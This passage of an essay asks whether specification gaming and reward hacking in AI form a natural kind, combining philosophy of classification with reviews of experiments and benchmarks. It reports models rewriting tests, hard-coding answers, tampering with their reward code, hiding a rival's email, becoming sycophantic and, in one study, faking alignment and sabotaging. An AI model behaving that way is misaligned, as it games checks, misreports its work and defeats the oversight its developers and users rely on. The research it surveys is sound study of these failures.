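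A forecaster may therefore group cases of specification gaming broadly or narrowly, depending on the question, as long as a real mechanism matches the chosen group. Exploits that arise through selection by a score meet this condition, but the set of all cases in which a designer was disappointed does not, because disappointment can also have unrelated causes, such as a power cut.

### Clusters without a mechanism

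Because the mechanism requirement causes so much trouble, some philosophers have proposed relaxing or dropping it. Khalidi keeps the causes but doesn't require them to form a mechanism. On his view, a kind is a highly connected point in a network of causes, a property or group of properties that regularly brings about many others, usually with the help of background conditions. For instance, beryllium's atomic number helps cause its rigidity, but only within a certain temperature range.

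This view fits the patchy table rather well. Selection by an imperfect score would be the central point in the network, and the ability to predict what a judge will notice would be a background condition for strong concealment. An evolved circuit lacks that ability, but its failure to anticipate a new judge would not exclude it from the kind, just as beryllium is still beryllium at temperatures where it isn't rigid. However, if we choose background conditions too generously, we could excuse any missing property. Onishi and Serpico add that the view inherits all three of Craver's problems, since we still have to decide how much detail a network should show and whether a factor belongs to the kind or to the background.

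Slater goes further and drops causes from the definition. He argues that a mechanism is not sufficient for a reliable cluster, using the example of a guest-room thermostat that keeps the temperature steady when it has power. If the wiring is faulty, the room may be cold by morning. He also argues that a mechanism is not necessary, since two closely related species of fruit fly may stay alike because nothing has yet driven them apart. On his view, inference depends on the properties staying together, whatever the reason.

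He calls the relevant sort of stability "cliquish". If five friends usually go about together, seeing three of them at the shops is a good sign that the other two are nearby. Similarly, properties P, Q, R, S and T form a stable cluster if finding several of them in one thing makes it likely that the thing has the others, and would still do so under a range of different circumstances. An individual thing need not keep the properties for long.

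Suppose researchers examine 200 exploits by coding agents, of which 100 carry over to new tasks and 40 are hidden from the person checking the work. If the two properties are unrelated, about 20 of the hidden exploits should also carry over. If 36 do, the transfer rate is 90 per cent among hidden exploits, compared with 50 per cent overall, and the properties are cliquish in this sample. To be stable, they would also have to go together in other models, on other tasks and under other scoring rules. The existing collections of anecdotes don't count exploits that lacked the properties, so they can't provide such figures.

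Reynolds (2025) has already applied this approach to AI. *From Checklists to Clusters* treats general intelligence as a homeostatic property cluster, made up of abilities such as reasoning and memory plus whatever keeps them working together. Reynolds objects to evaluations that test an AI system once and give every ability equal weight. In his view, a model that reasons well today but fails on similar problems a day later has shown something more fragile than reasoning ability.

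One of his proposed measures compares a system's scores in ten areas with its scores when the tests are repeated after a delay or without outside aids. The correlation between the two sets of scores, *r*, shows whether the pattern of strengths and weaknesses has survived. The index is (1 + *r*)/2, so a correlation of 0.6 would give 0.8. If the tests are repeated under several different conditions, the correlations are averaged after a standard transformation. The paper offers this as a method for laboratories to try. The weights it suggests for the different abilities come from research on people and may not suit machines.

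To adapt the measure to specification gaming, researchers could record how often a coding agent rewrites its tests, looks up stored answers, hard-codes results and misreports what it did. They could then hide the scorer, patch one exploit or change the wording of the task, and measure again. If the pattern stayed similar, that would be some evidence of a stable cluster within that agent. Reynolds stresses that clusters within an individual differ from clusters across a population, so researchers would have to repeat the test on many agents before it supported claims about coding agents in general.

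Even a clear result would leave open how far the cluster extends. Onishi and Serpico argue that Slater's account cannot explain some scientific inferences because they depend on assumptions about an underlying process. Forecasting seems to depend on such assumptions. A forecaster who knows only that concealment and transfer go together in this year's coding agents cannot tell whether a new training method will separate them. Knowing why they go together would let the forecaster check whether the new method affects the cause. Stable clustering may be enough for an engineer testing the next version of a familiar model, since Slater allows each science to decide how much stability its purposes require.

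### The fit with scientific practice

Ereshefsky and Reydon argue instead that Boyd's account leaves out many categories that successful sciences use. Microbiologists, for example, usually assign bacteria to species using several tests, including whether their DNA is at least 70 per cent similar by a laboratory measure. They chose this threshold because it gives stable and recognisable groups, and they make no claim about a mechanism that holds each species together. Khalidi replies by citing an argument that the scheme is merely convenient, and that even scientists who use it call it pragmatic. On this view, an account of natural kinds need not cover it.

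Functional kinds raise a problem closer to specification gaming. Ereshefsky and Reydon mention the philosopher Elliott Sober's suggestion about predators, which may all share a few properties because of what they do, but too few to form the rich cluster that Boyd's account requires. Ecologists can say useful things about predators in general, but knowing how a shark hunts reveals little about a spider. Specification gaming may be a similarly thin kind. If so, the empty cells in the table would be empty because there is little more to find, rather than because evidence is missing.

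They also point out that a kind can include lasting differences. A slime mould spends part of its life as separate cells that forage alone, and part as a single stalk that reproduces. Boyd's account has trouble with such differences because it concentrates on similarities. Gaming may similarly vary with circumstances. A coding agent might cheat openly when nobody penalises it and covertly when somebody does, and a researcher who looked only for similarities would classify these as two different behaviours.

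Ereshefsky and Reydon propose that a classification identifies natural kinds if its sorting rules serve its purpose, if researchers can test it, and if it extends to new cases with more empirical success than its rivals. Whether specification gaming qualifies therefore depends partly on what the term is for. Grouping systems that score highly without doing what their designers intended works well for alerting designers to loopholes, and the 2020 definition extended easily to coding agents that alter their tests. Sorting by outcome may be the wrong rule for predicting how future systems will behave, because systems with similar outcomes can respond differently to the same change.

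### Descent and convergence

Things may resemble one another because they have a common origin or because separate processes led to the same result. Khalidi describes a clear case of separate processes, in which Arctic cod and Antarctic notothenioid fish both make proteins that stop their blood from freezing, but with different genes. Members of one species, by contrast, are alike largely because they share ancestors.

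Ereshefsky and Reydon note that biologists who classify species give priority to ancestry, so two lineages with no shared history count as different species however similar they are. Sorting machine behaviour by ancestry would group o3's cheating with o3's honest code, which came from the same training, and the evolved radio with Layzell's real oscillators, so specification gaming would not be a category.

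But ancestry isn't the only basis for a kind. Khalidi points out that real kinds can cut across one another. Honeybee and lobster larvae belong to different species, yet biologists can generalize about larvae, which are specialized for feeding. He also describes kinds whose members have the same type of history without a common origin. Sedimentary rocks, for example, form when wind, water or gravity moves particles that later settle and become compacted. These rocks aren't copied from one another and vary widely in composition, but many have visible layers because of how they formed.

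If specification gaming is a kind across all optimizers, it is probably a kind like sedimentary rock, defined by how its members form. Each exploit forms when a search finds a gap between the score and what the designer intended, so we can expect exploits to share the features this process produces, such as a tendency to recur, but not an internal structure. This limits what we can learn about a coding agent from an evolved circuit, but what we do learn should also apply to new optimizers, since it doesn't depend on their ancestry.

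Coding agents are more closely related to one another. They have learned from overlapping collections of human writing, including a great deal of code and discussion of how tests work, and their developers use similar training methods. Some are further-trained versions of the same earlier model. It is therefore reasonable to expect a finding about one coding agent to hold for others, even when it concerns a quirk unrelated to optimization. But for the same reason, ten coding agents that cheat in the same way are much weaker evidence about optimizers in general than ten unrelated systems would be. Resemblances that persist only because nothing has disturbed them, as with Slater's fruit flies, could also disappear when developers change the training data or method.

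This affects how much weight we can give to matching exploits. FunSearch and o3 tampered with their scorers in much the same way, but language models wrote both sets of programs, so the resemblance may come partly from what the models learned from human code. Novikov's explanation of FunSearch's creativity counts against this, though he didn't test it. The bodies that scored by falling over are a better example of convergence, because neither search drew on human writing. They show that unrelated optimizers can find the same gap, but they aren't evidence about concealment or transfer.

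## Proposals to split the category

If cases of specification gaming share little beyond their definition, it may be better to split the category. AI researchers have proposed several ways to do so. Philosophers have made similar proposals about emotions and concepts, and the disputes that followed show what counts as a good reason for a split.

The philosopher Paul Griffiths, in *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, restates an argument from his 1997 book that emotions are not a natural kind. If someone pokes you in the back outside a nightclub, you spin round with a threatening expression before you can think. This brief, automatic response uses old brain structures that humans share with many other vertebrates. Guilt about a failing marriage is a slower response to much more complex information. Griffiths thinks the theories that best explain one will not explain the other, so psychologists should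 study them separately.

He also points out that a category can have a clear definition without being a kind. Vitamins are alike in that the human body cannot make them or can do so only in favourable conditions. But they are chemically diverse and do different jobs in the body, and deficiencies in them cause diseases with different courses. Individual vitamins are natural kinds, but vitamins as a group have no general nature for scientists to discover. Specification gaming, which has had a workable definition since 2020, could be a category of this sort.

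Machery makes a similar argument about concepts in *Doing without Concepts* (2009). In his *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, he defines a concept of dogs, for example, as the information about dogs that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default when categorizing or reasoning. He thinks a person has several such bodies of information, including a summary of what dogs are typically like (a prototype), memories of particular dogs (exemplars) and knowledge of why dogs are as they are (a theory). Because these have little in common, he recommends that psychologists stop using the term "concept" and study each under its own name.

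Critics dispute different parts of this argument. In *A Response to Machery's Response*, Virtel reports that he and Gualtiero Piccinini found too little evidence that people use prototypes and exemplars in distinct mental processes. A review of *Doing Without Concepts* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* says that Machery's discussion falls far short of justifying so drastic a conclusion. The commentary *Theoretical indispensability of concepts* defends the general category by arguing that if a model that includes a functional category explains and unifies more than models without it, there is initial reason to consider the category a kind.

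A case for splitting specification gaming needs evidence that the proposed classes have different causes and that findings about one class often don't hold for another. Dropping the general term would also require showing that it explains nothing the narrower terms leave out.

### Faulty rewards and stated tasks

One proposal separates two things that researchers often call reward hacking. In misspecified-reward exploitation, reinforcement learning strengthens unwanted behaviour because the training reward scores it highly. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task described in its instructions, for example by altering the tests it is supposed to pass. Both score well on a proxy while missing the target, but the proxies differ. Misspecified-reward exploitation raises the training reward at the expense of what the developer wanted, while task gaming raises a measure that the model has information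 about, and that may not have been used in training, at the expense of what the user wanted.

Task gaming and misspecified-reward exploitation also require different evidence. Anyone can recognise task gaming from a record of what the model did. Diagnosing misspecified-reward exploitation also requires comparing the reward the developers trained the model on with the reward they should have used. A researcher could introduce specification gaming with the racing boat example and then demonstrate it with a trained language model that cheats at chess. This would establish that the model games tasks, but not whether a faulty reward taught it to.

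Faulty rewards and task gaming can apparently occur without each other. A model trained on people's ratings may learn to flatter them, or to overuse a word such as "genuinely" because the raters happened to like it, and neither habit is cheating on a task. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, it may learn to stop mentioning the shortcut but still take it. Conversely, entirely accurate rewards might teach a model to be persistent, and it might then cheat on a task it can't solve honestly. Nobody has shown that this happened in any commercial model, though some experiments have produced task gaming without a faulty reward.

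Griffiths faced a similar question about whether his categories of emotion are distinct. Following work by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, many theorists think that complex emotions such as guilt are elaborations of basic ones such as fear. The philosopher Jesse Prinz compared basic emotions to hard liquor and complex emotions to cocktails. If every complex emotion contains a basic one, emotions may have a common core. Griffiths replies that basic emotions can occur alone, as in phobias, but he suspects that his critics care more about whether complex emotions can occur without basic ones.

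The same asymmetry matters for specification gaming. Misspecified-reward exploitation can occur without task gaming, as with the boat-racing agent, which had no task description. It is unclear how often task gaming in commercial models arises without a faulty reward. If it never does, the split only separates misspecified-reward exploitation from one of its effects. If it often does, findings about faulty rewards will be a poor guide to task gaming.

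The remedy also depends on what causes task gaming. If it comes only from faulty rewards, developers can reduce it by closing loopholes in the training tasks. If it also comes from a general drive to appear successful, closing loopholes will not be enough, and developers may have to train models to admit when a task is too hard for them.

Splitting a category does not guarantee that each part will be a kind. According to *Emotions and Natural Kinds*, only the fast, automatic emotions currently have strong evidence of being a kind in Boyd's sense. Griffiths objects to individual emotion categories for the same reason he objects to emotion in general. As *Griffiths Elimination and Psychopathology* explains, he thinks everyday psychology often treats mixed cases as one unified emotion. Task gaming could be mixed in this way, because a model that cheats out of a trained habit would respond differently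 to a clearer instruction than one that misreads the user's wishes.

The proposal was designed for reinforcement learning and language models, so applying it to older cases requires broadening its terms. Selection in Layzell's experiment pushed up an explicit fitness score, so the evolved radio belongs with misspecified-reward exploitation if "reward" includes fitness. CycleGAN belongs there too if "reward" includes its loss. Neither system receives instructions, so neither can game a task. If we attributed an implicit reward to every kind of training, including training to predict text, every unwanted habit would count as exploiting some reward, and the term would no longer distinguish anything.

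### Whether a finished model has a specification to game

Some researchers think that much of what people call task gaming should not count as specification gaming. The boat received a high reward for circling, and evolutionary searches gave high scores to the exploits they kept. But if a user asks a coding agent to debug a program and the agent deletes a unit test, it is hard to name an objective on which this scores well. The user would rate it badly if they found out, and it doesn't satisfy the literal request either, because deleting a test is not debugging. If the user had added "don't cheat", the agent would have broken its specification rather than followed it to the letter.

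On this view, "lying and cheating" would be a better description. Another option is to name the suspected origin, as in "generalizing from training that rewarded loopholes". This has the advantage of stating a hypothesis that "reward hacking" only implies: that the model would not cheat if its training had contained no successful loopholes.

Others reply that the proxy is the reward in training and the evaluator's score in an evaluation, even if no one trains on that score. Suppose a researcher builds a test environment for a friend, and a model scores well in it by doing something the researcher didn't want. It would be strange if the researcher had to find out whether the friend had used the score in training before calling this specification gaming. By this standard, o3 gamed METR's scorer even though its score brought it no reward.

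The reply is weaker when nobody is computing a score. The closest thing to a proxy is then the user's belief that the model did what they wanted. Deleting a test might count as gaming that belief, but only if it fools the user.

This is partly a dispute about how to use a word, since both sides agree about what the models did. But it also affects which generalizations extend to new cases, because many generalizations about specification gaming concern what happens when something optimizes a proxy, such as the claim that a stronger search finds more exploits. In METR's evaluations, no outside process was pushing the score up, so that claim applies only if the model itself was searching for a high score or if earlier training had optimized a similar one. The 2020 definition does not settle whether anything must be optimizing the objective.

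### Reward for its own sake

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, divides the cases by what the system is trying to achieve. He notes that a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues used "reward hacking" for two different behaviours. In reward optimization, a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting its reward function to always return the largest possible number. In specification gaming, a system finds unintended ways to produce outputs that earn more reward, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. His use of "specification gaming" is narrower than the 2020 definition.

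Turner holds that what researchers have observed in language models is almost purely specification gaming in his sense. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its language model Claude towards modifying its own reward function, which Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials. This supports his view on tampering, but he acknowledges that there are no experimental data on whether a system might leave the reward mechanism alone and still choose its actions because they bring reward. Such a system could behave exactly like one with other motives.

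A model's written reasoning doesn't establish that it seeks reward for its own sake either. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating how AI systems talk in the text it learned from, or pursuing reward as a means to something else. Turner therefore proposes to test what the system chooses when it can either receive the reward or complete the task, but not both. A reward optimizer would reliably choose the reward. He predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce such a system, and would count himself wrong if a system trained this way chose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time in varied settings and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

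One objection to his distinction concerns a model that was asked to make a function run quickly and overwrote the timer so that it read zero. This looks like reward optimization, because the model altered the apparatus that produces the number. It also looks like specification gaming, because the task, read literally, was to get a low reading. A possible answer is that the timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function and not part of it, so this is specification gaming. But the classification then depends on where we draw the boundary of the reward function, the same difficulty Craver raises about mechanisms.

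Turner's choice test works better for the timer case than his examples do. We could let the model choose between a fast program with a broken timer and a slow program with a timer that reads zero. But his published prediction also requires the system to influence the reward signal itself, which raises the boundary problem again.

If the test works, it identifies a real difference in causes, because two systems that behave alike now would behave differently once doing the task no longer earned the most reward. So far, though, one of Turner's two classes, systems that pursue reward for its own sake, is nearly empty. His distinction is therefore more useful as a warning against generalizing from one class to the other than as a way of sorting recorded cases. We could learn little about reward-seeking systems from thousands of cases of language models hard-coding test answers. Turner considers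 such systems more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned what reward is by the time reinforcement learning begins.

### Flawed scores and leaky environments

The two groups in *AI Finds A Way*, flawed reward signals and environments that permit too much, are easier to apply to the recorded cases. In one set of StarCraft experiments, the reward counted damage to enemy units and their shields. Units of one race regenerate their shields, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of killing the units. *AI Finds A Way* attributes this exploit to the reward. It attributes another StarCraft exploit, the retreat that left the fighting to the built-in game AI, to the environment.

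But the compilers add that this second case would have belonged with the flawed rewards if the team had penalised the agents for the handover instead of changing the boundary rules. For the hiders who backed away behind a wall forever, the researchers changed both the reward and the playing area. The compilers file that case under the environment for that reason, but admit it could easily have gone with the flawed rewards.

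A split that sorts cases by their repair cannot be used to choose the repair, and many cases can be repaired in more than one way. The boat would probably have raced if the targets had not reappeared, or if the reward had tracked progress round the course. In Pokémon Red, the agent's flower-watching exploit depended on a reward for novelty, animated scenery and direct access to the screen's pixels. Whidden removed the exploit by changing the novelty threshold, but hiding the flowers' exact shapes and colours from the agent would also have removed it.

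The grouping also separates cases with the same cause. In one experiment from the collection, researchers trained a neural network to imitate the game Doom and then trained an agent to play inside the imitation. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting fireballs, which doesn't work in the real game. The researchers explained that such an agent tends to visit situations unlike those in the imitation's training data, where the imitation's predictions are wrong. In another case, OpenAI accidentally trained a language model too hard against a learned model of positive sentiment. The language model steered every story towards a wedding party, apparently because the sentiment model was more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

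In both cases, an optimizer pushed a learned model into a region where its predictions were no longer reliable. A strict reading puts the two cases in different groups, because the Doom imitation is an environment and the sentiment model is a reward. But anyone trying to predict how the next learned model will fail should consider them together. This fits the mathematical result that a flawed reward and a flawed simulator have the same form.

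### One cause and four levels

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, instead assumes that all the varieties have a single cause. It calls this the proxy compression hypothesis. People judge an answer by many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. A training score compresses these into something much simpler, often a single number, so very different answers can receive the same score. For example, a valid proof can score the same as a fabricated argument that reaches the same result.

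Suppose careful reasoning solves 60 problems out of 100 and a learned trick gets the right answer on 70. A checker that scores only final answers will favour the trick. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimization pushes models into such blind spots because high scores are easier to get there. The evaluator and the model may also adapt to each other during training in ways that make the blind spots persist.

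One proposal sorts exploits by what the model exploits. At the feature level, a model amplifies surface traits that correlate with high scores, such as length or flattery. At the representation level, it skips the real work and produces something that looks equivalent, such as invented reasoning. At the evaluator level, it manipulates the judge, and at the environment level, it tampers with the tests, logs or cameras through which the judge sees the result. The proposal predicts that models will move up these levels as they become more capable.

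The best evidence for a common cause is that the same exploit appears under different training methods. Padding appears both when models are trained against a learned model of human preferences and when they are trained on the preferences directly. Scoring models that grade reasoning step by step tend to favour longer steps even when the logic is the same. This suggests that the preference for length doesn't come from a fault in one algorithm.

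The hypothesis is weaker as an account of specification gaming in general. Every usable score leaves something out, including scores nobody has gamed, so compression alone can't explain why some scores fail, just as hackability could not. Mutual adaptation can't be necessary either, because Layzell's fitness function did not adapt to his circuits. Tampering with tests also fits awkwardly, because an agent that rewrites its tests changes the apparatus rather than merely exploiting what the score omits. Wang and colleagues cover such cases by saying the reward depends on the observed state of the world, not its true state. But if that counts as compression, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that the proxy is imperfect.

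The levels do not divide causes either, since all four are supposed to share one. They are more useful as a guide to where to look. Even a single behaviour can fall under more than one level. Wang and colleagues place flattery at the feature level, but they assign arguments built to suit the user's beliefs to the representation level, separating them from stock phrases of agreement. They think simple penalties can remove the phrases but not the tailored arguments, which would be a reason to treat the two separately whatever their level. The expectation that gaming climbs the levels as systems become more capable is also doubtful, because the environment level includes camera tricks, and the grasping hand learned one from a random start, without a language model's knowledge.

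The table applies four of the schemes to the same cases. Where the proponents have not classified a case, the entry follows from their definitions.

| Case | Faulty reward or stated task | Turner | *AI Finds A Way* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand that only seemed to grasp | Faulty reward | Specification gaming | Flawed score | Environment level |
| StarCraft retreat | Faulty reward | Specification gaming | Leaky environment, given the repair | Environment level |
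| Padded answers | Faulty reward | Specification gaming | Flawed score | Feature level |
| Overwritten timer | Stated task, with the origin unknown | Disputed | Depends on the repair | Environment level |

One scheme classifies the grasping hand under the score because it treats the human judge as the source of the reward, while another classifies it under the environment because it treats the camera as part of the surroundings. Nobody disputes what the hand did or how it learned to do it. Both classifications are reasonable, but we can't tell from either how the hand would respond to a change in its training.

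### Types that come from vocabulary

Some divisions reflect existing terminology more than differences between cases. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) gives specification gaming as another name for reward hacking, then lists it as one of six types. Another of the six is "proxy optimization", pursuing a measure that correlates poorly with the true objective. The racing boat, the paper's example of specification gaming, also fits that definition.

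Each of the six types has its own detector. The one for specification gaming looks for an unusual ratio between the proxy score and the true score, while the one for proxy optimization looks for a fall in the correlation between them. On 2,156 expert-labelled training episodes, the combined system found 81.7 per cent of the real cases, and 78.4 per cent of the episodes it flagged were real cases. This is good evidence that the detectors work in combination, but not that the six types are distinct.

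The other 13,091 episodes had no expert labels, so the paper counted an episode as reward hacking if at least three of the six detectors agreed. This suggests that the types are not separate kinds, because the rule makes sense only if they overlap heavily. If each type had its own symptoms, a clear case would often set off only one detector, and the rule would miss it.

The proposal to separate faulty rewards from stated tasks and Turner's proposal are the most likely of these to track causal differences, because each predicts that systems that behave alike will respond differently to some change. Machery wants psychologists to drop the term "concept", but researchers could accept both of these proposals and still keep the general term "specification gaming". The Doom agent and the wedding parties show why the term may still be useful. A developer who knew only about faulty rewards might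 not think to look for the same failure in a learned simulator, but one who saw both as proxies under optimization pressure would have a reason to check.

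## Whether different forms of gaming in language models have a common cause

Experiments on language models can test some of the causal claims in the proposals to split specification gaming. If a model has one general tendency to raise its score by any available means, training it on one exploit should make it use others, and a change that reduces one form of gaming should usually reduce the rest. If each exploit is a separate habit, training on one should leave the others unchanged. Several forms could also increase together without a shared tendency, because a single stage of training might teach several habits at once, so the most direct test is to train a model on one exploit and look for others.

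### Training on one exploit and testing for others

In an early experiment of this type, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that began with simple gaming and moved on to more serious interference with the scoring. Some of the models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which no earlier task had taught them to do. Turner's figure of 8 cases in 33,000 trials comes from this work. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the quality of 19 studies, including this one, and noted that the behaviour persisted through both retraining against simple gaming and training to be harmless.

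The experiment is some evidence for a common cause, because the early exploits have little in common with rewriting a reward function except that both raise a score. The evidence is weak because the rate was low, and a strong general tendency should have appeared more often. Uuk and colleagues also doubt that such a series of tasks would arise in normal training.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) used demonstrations instead of rewards. It trained GPT-4.1 and some smaller models on short, harmless writing and coding tasks whose instructions state how the answer will be scored, with example answers that exploit the scoring. Taylor and colleagues report that the trained models found new exploits in new settings, and in some cases misbehaved in ways unrelated to scoring. This also favours a common cause, but the demonstrations already covered several types of exploit, from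 padding text with the right words to defeating a test, so some of the new exploits may have resembled the old ones.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used coding tasks from the company's production training, which brought their study closer to ordinary practice. Their model learned to exploit the tests. According to Wang and colleagues, it later pretended to go along with its training, cooperated with malicious goals, and took actions resembling sabotage when it worked as an agent. Most of these later behaviours are not specification gaming, because they don't raise a stated score. If they share a cause with the exploits, that cause extends beyond specification gaming.

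The Anthropic researchers also changed the instructions used during training to present the exploit as acceptable. The model still learned the exploit, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the misbehaviour had spread because the model learned to do something its instructions implied was wrong, not because it learned a particular exploit. A common cause of this type could operate only in systems that process language.

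*Countdown-Code* (2026) made a related change in a simpler setting. The model has to combine given numbers into a sum that reaches a target, and it can earn the reward either by finding a valid sum or by overriding the function that checks it. The researchers added a passage to the training prompts describing this loophole and how to use it. When they left the passage out at test time, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B almost entirely stopped cheating. The paper concludes that the cheating depended on the prompt and had not become a settled trait. The test did not look for other exploits, so it does not favour either one cause or several, but it shows that a model can learn an exploit as a response to one cue without acquiring a general habit.

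Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained models to game coding tasks, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs, and found that the models also became more sycophantic. Their tendency to abandon correct answers when a user disagreed rose by 22.5 per cent, although nothing in the training rewarded agreement. Sycophancy rose faster once the gains from gaming code had levelled off. For comparison, ordinary training against a learned model of human preferences raised the sycophancy rate of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three small models in the study, from 34.1 to 67.6 per cent.

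This is better evidence for a common cause than the Denison result, because the effect is larger and the two behaviours look so different. However, the researchers had explicitly tasked their model with finding weaknesses in the learned reward while avoiding a detector. A model that practises finding weaknesses may transfer that skill more readily than one that comes across a single exploit in ordinary training.

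### Gaming learned from correct labels and from documents

Task gaming can also arise when no reward favours it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), researchers instructed a model to cheat, discarded every answer in which it did, and trained it on the remaining answers with the instruction removed. The model then cheated more often on tasks of the same type. The researchers think this happened because the honest answers still contained reasoning about how to cheat, which the model learned along with the answers.

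Anthropic's *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025) trained models on invented documents instead of tasks. The documents described an AI assistant that often cheats, but did not show it cheating on any particular task. These models became more inclined to game, while models trained on documents about an assistant that never cheats became less inclined to.

Both experiments count against the idea that faulty rewards cause all task gaming. They are weaker evidence against a single underlying tendency, since the same tendency could arise in different ways, just as people can catch HIV in different ways. To test this, researchers could compare a model that learned to cheat from documents with one that learned it from rewards, and check whether both use the same range of exploits and respond to the same remedies. Neither experiment made that comparison.

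What counts as a correct label can also be unclear. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) concerns models that reach the right answer to a science problem by a shortcut, such as trying candidate answers until one fits. It conjectures that this is a sensible policy when training rewards only a matching final answer. Suppose a model cannot derive the answer to a problem but can find it by guessing and checking three times in ten. Giving up earns nothing and guessing earns 0.3 on average, so training favours guessing, even though every answer it rewards is correct. Whether such a reward is faulty depends on whether the designer wanted only an answer or also a derivation. The paper's hypothesis is untested, and it proposes a controlled training experiment to check it.

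### Eight settings before and after reasoning training

If reward training teaches a general tendency to game, models that have been through it should show this tendency even on tasks unlike those they trained on. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for this in the eight settings below.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
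|---|---|
| Customer service | Offering the link for rating the conversation to friendly customers more often than to hostile ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Easy programming problems | Writing code that passes every test, including one that is wrong |
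| Hard programming problems | The same, on harder problems |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highly |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a harmful action that the prompt links to high reward |

The customer service and email settings measure gaming as the difference in how often a model does something under two conditions. For example, if a model hides an email about a rival email assistant in 40 per cent of runs and hides a similar email about a different product in 10 per cent, its gaming rate is 30 per cent. The subtraction is sensible because a model might hide such emails for innocent reasons.

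Every leading model in the study gamed at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 gamed most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. But the settings that produced the most gaming differed from model to model.

The central comparison used four pairs of models with public weights. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by giving the first reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to improve how a model works through problems. The pairs were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3. In all four pairs, the second model gamed more often than the first, by 32 to 170 per cent. The smallest rise was in OLMo, whose first version had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of two models from the other pairs. The next smallest was 56 per cent.

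Averaged over the models, the rate of gaming rose after reasoning training in seven of the eight settings. This is what we would expect from a common cause, since most of these models had trained mainly on mathematics and programming but also gamed more when handling sales or customers. However, the rise averaged 301 per cent in the coding settings, which here include data entry, and 43 per cent in the others. At those averages, a model that gamed in 5 per cent of runs before training would game in about 20 per cent of coding runs afterwards and about 7 per cent of the rest. A general tendency alone would not explain this gap. One plausible explanation is that reasoning training adds a small general tendency to game and a much larger one specific to code.

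Part of the rise may also be due to greater skill. The earlier models often could not get far enough in the data entry task to have a chance to cheat. When the later models did cheat, they more often wrote about relevant facts, such as that the checker would accept any answer in the right format. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the later models thought about such facts more often or only wrote them down more often.

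A second experiment varied how much a finished model reasons before it answers. On average, all six models gamed more at high effort than at low effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. But every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. In the sales setting, more reasoning made the Claude models game less and made OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro game more. The two Claude models also gamed at least as much with reasoning switched off as at high effort. If all gaming came from deliberate planning, more reasoning should have increased it in every setting, so these results favour the view that gaming has several causes.

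The remedies had similarly uneven effects. In the three settings that contained an impossible task, the researchers gave models a way out, such as permission to skip it. In data entry this cut gaming to below 3 per cent for every model except Grok, which fell to 7 per cent. It worked less well in the programming settings, where OpenAI's and xAI's models gamed much less but the others gamed as much as before or slightly more. Telling models not to use the specific exploit almost eliminated gaming in the sales setting but again had a smaller effect in the programming ones. This fits the idea that models invent some answers because they believe every field must contain something, a belief that permission to skip removes, while they pass wrong tests out of a habit that is harder to change.

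Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that they had no access to the training of the commercial models, so they could not determine how much of the gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces. Closing loopholes in the training tasks would remove only the first cause.

### Different profiles in newer agents

Many tests of gaming in coding agents cover only a narrow range of exploits. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters programming tasks to make their tests contradict the stated requirements, so any program that passes must have cheated. *EvilGenie* (2025) sets programming problems in an environment where an agent can easily hard-code the answers or edit the tests. High rates of gaming on both would be good evidence that a model tends to game coding tasks, but neither benchmark can show whether that tendency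 extends beyond coding. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also question what *ImpossibleBench* measures, because a model facing contradictory tests may openly repair them in the belief that the task is broken.

Phan and colleagues tested nine current agents on ten categories of work, most of which have nothing to do with code. Each task implies that the agent should work unaided, and most contain a clue that leads to forbidden help. For instance, a writing test for a job interview contains log files that name another candidate's story. An agent counts as cheating if it opens that story, but not if it only notices the clue. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each of six agents attempted to cheat in six of the categories, along with each agent's average over all ten.

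| Agent | Mathematical research | Creative writing | Drawing | Knowledge work | Board games | Software engineering | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 5 | 90 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 35 | 0 | 55 | 25 | 0 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 75 | 80 | 56 | 94 | 34 | 53 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 82 | 0 | 72 |
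| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 15 | 78 |

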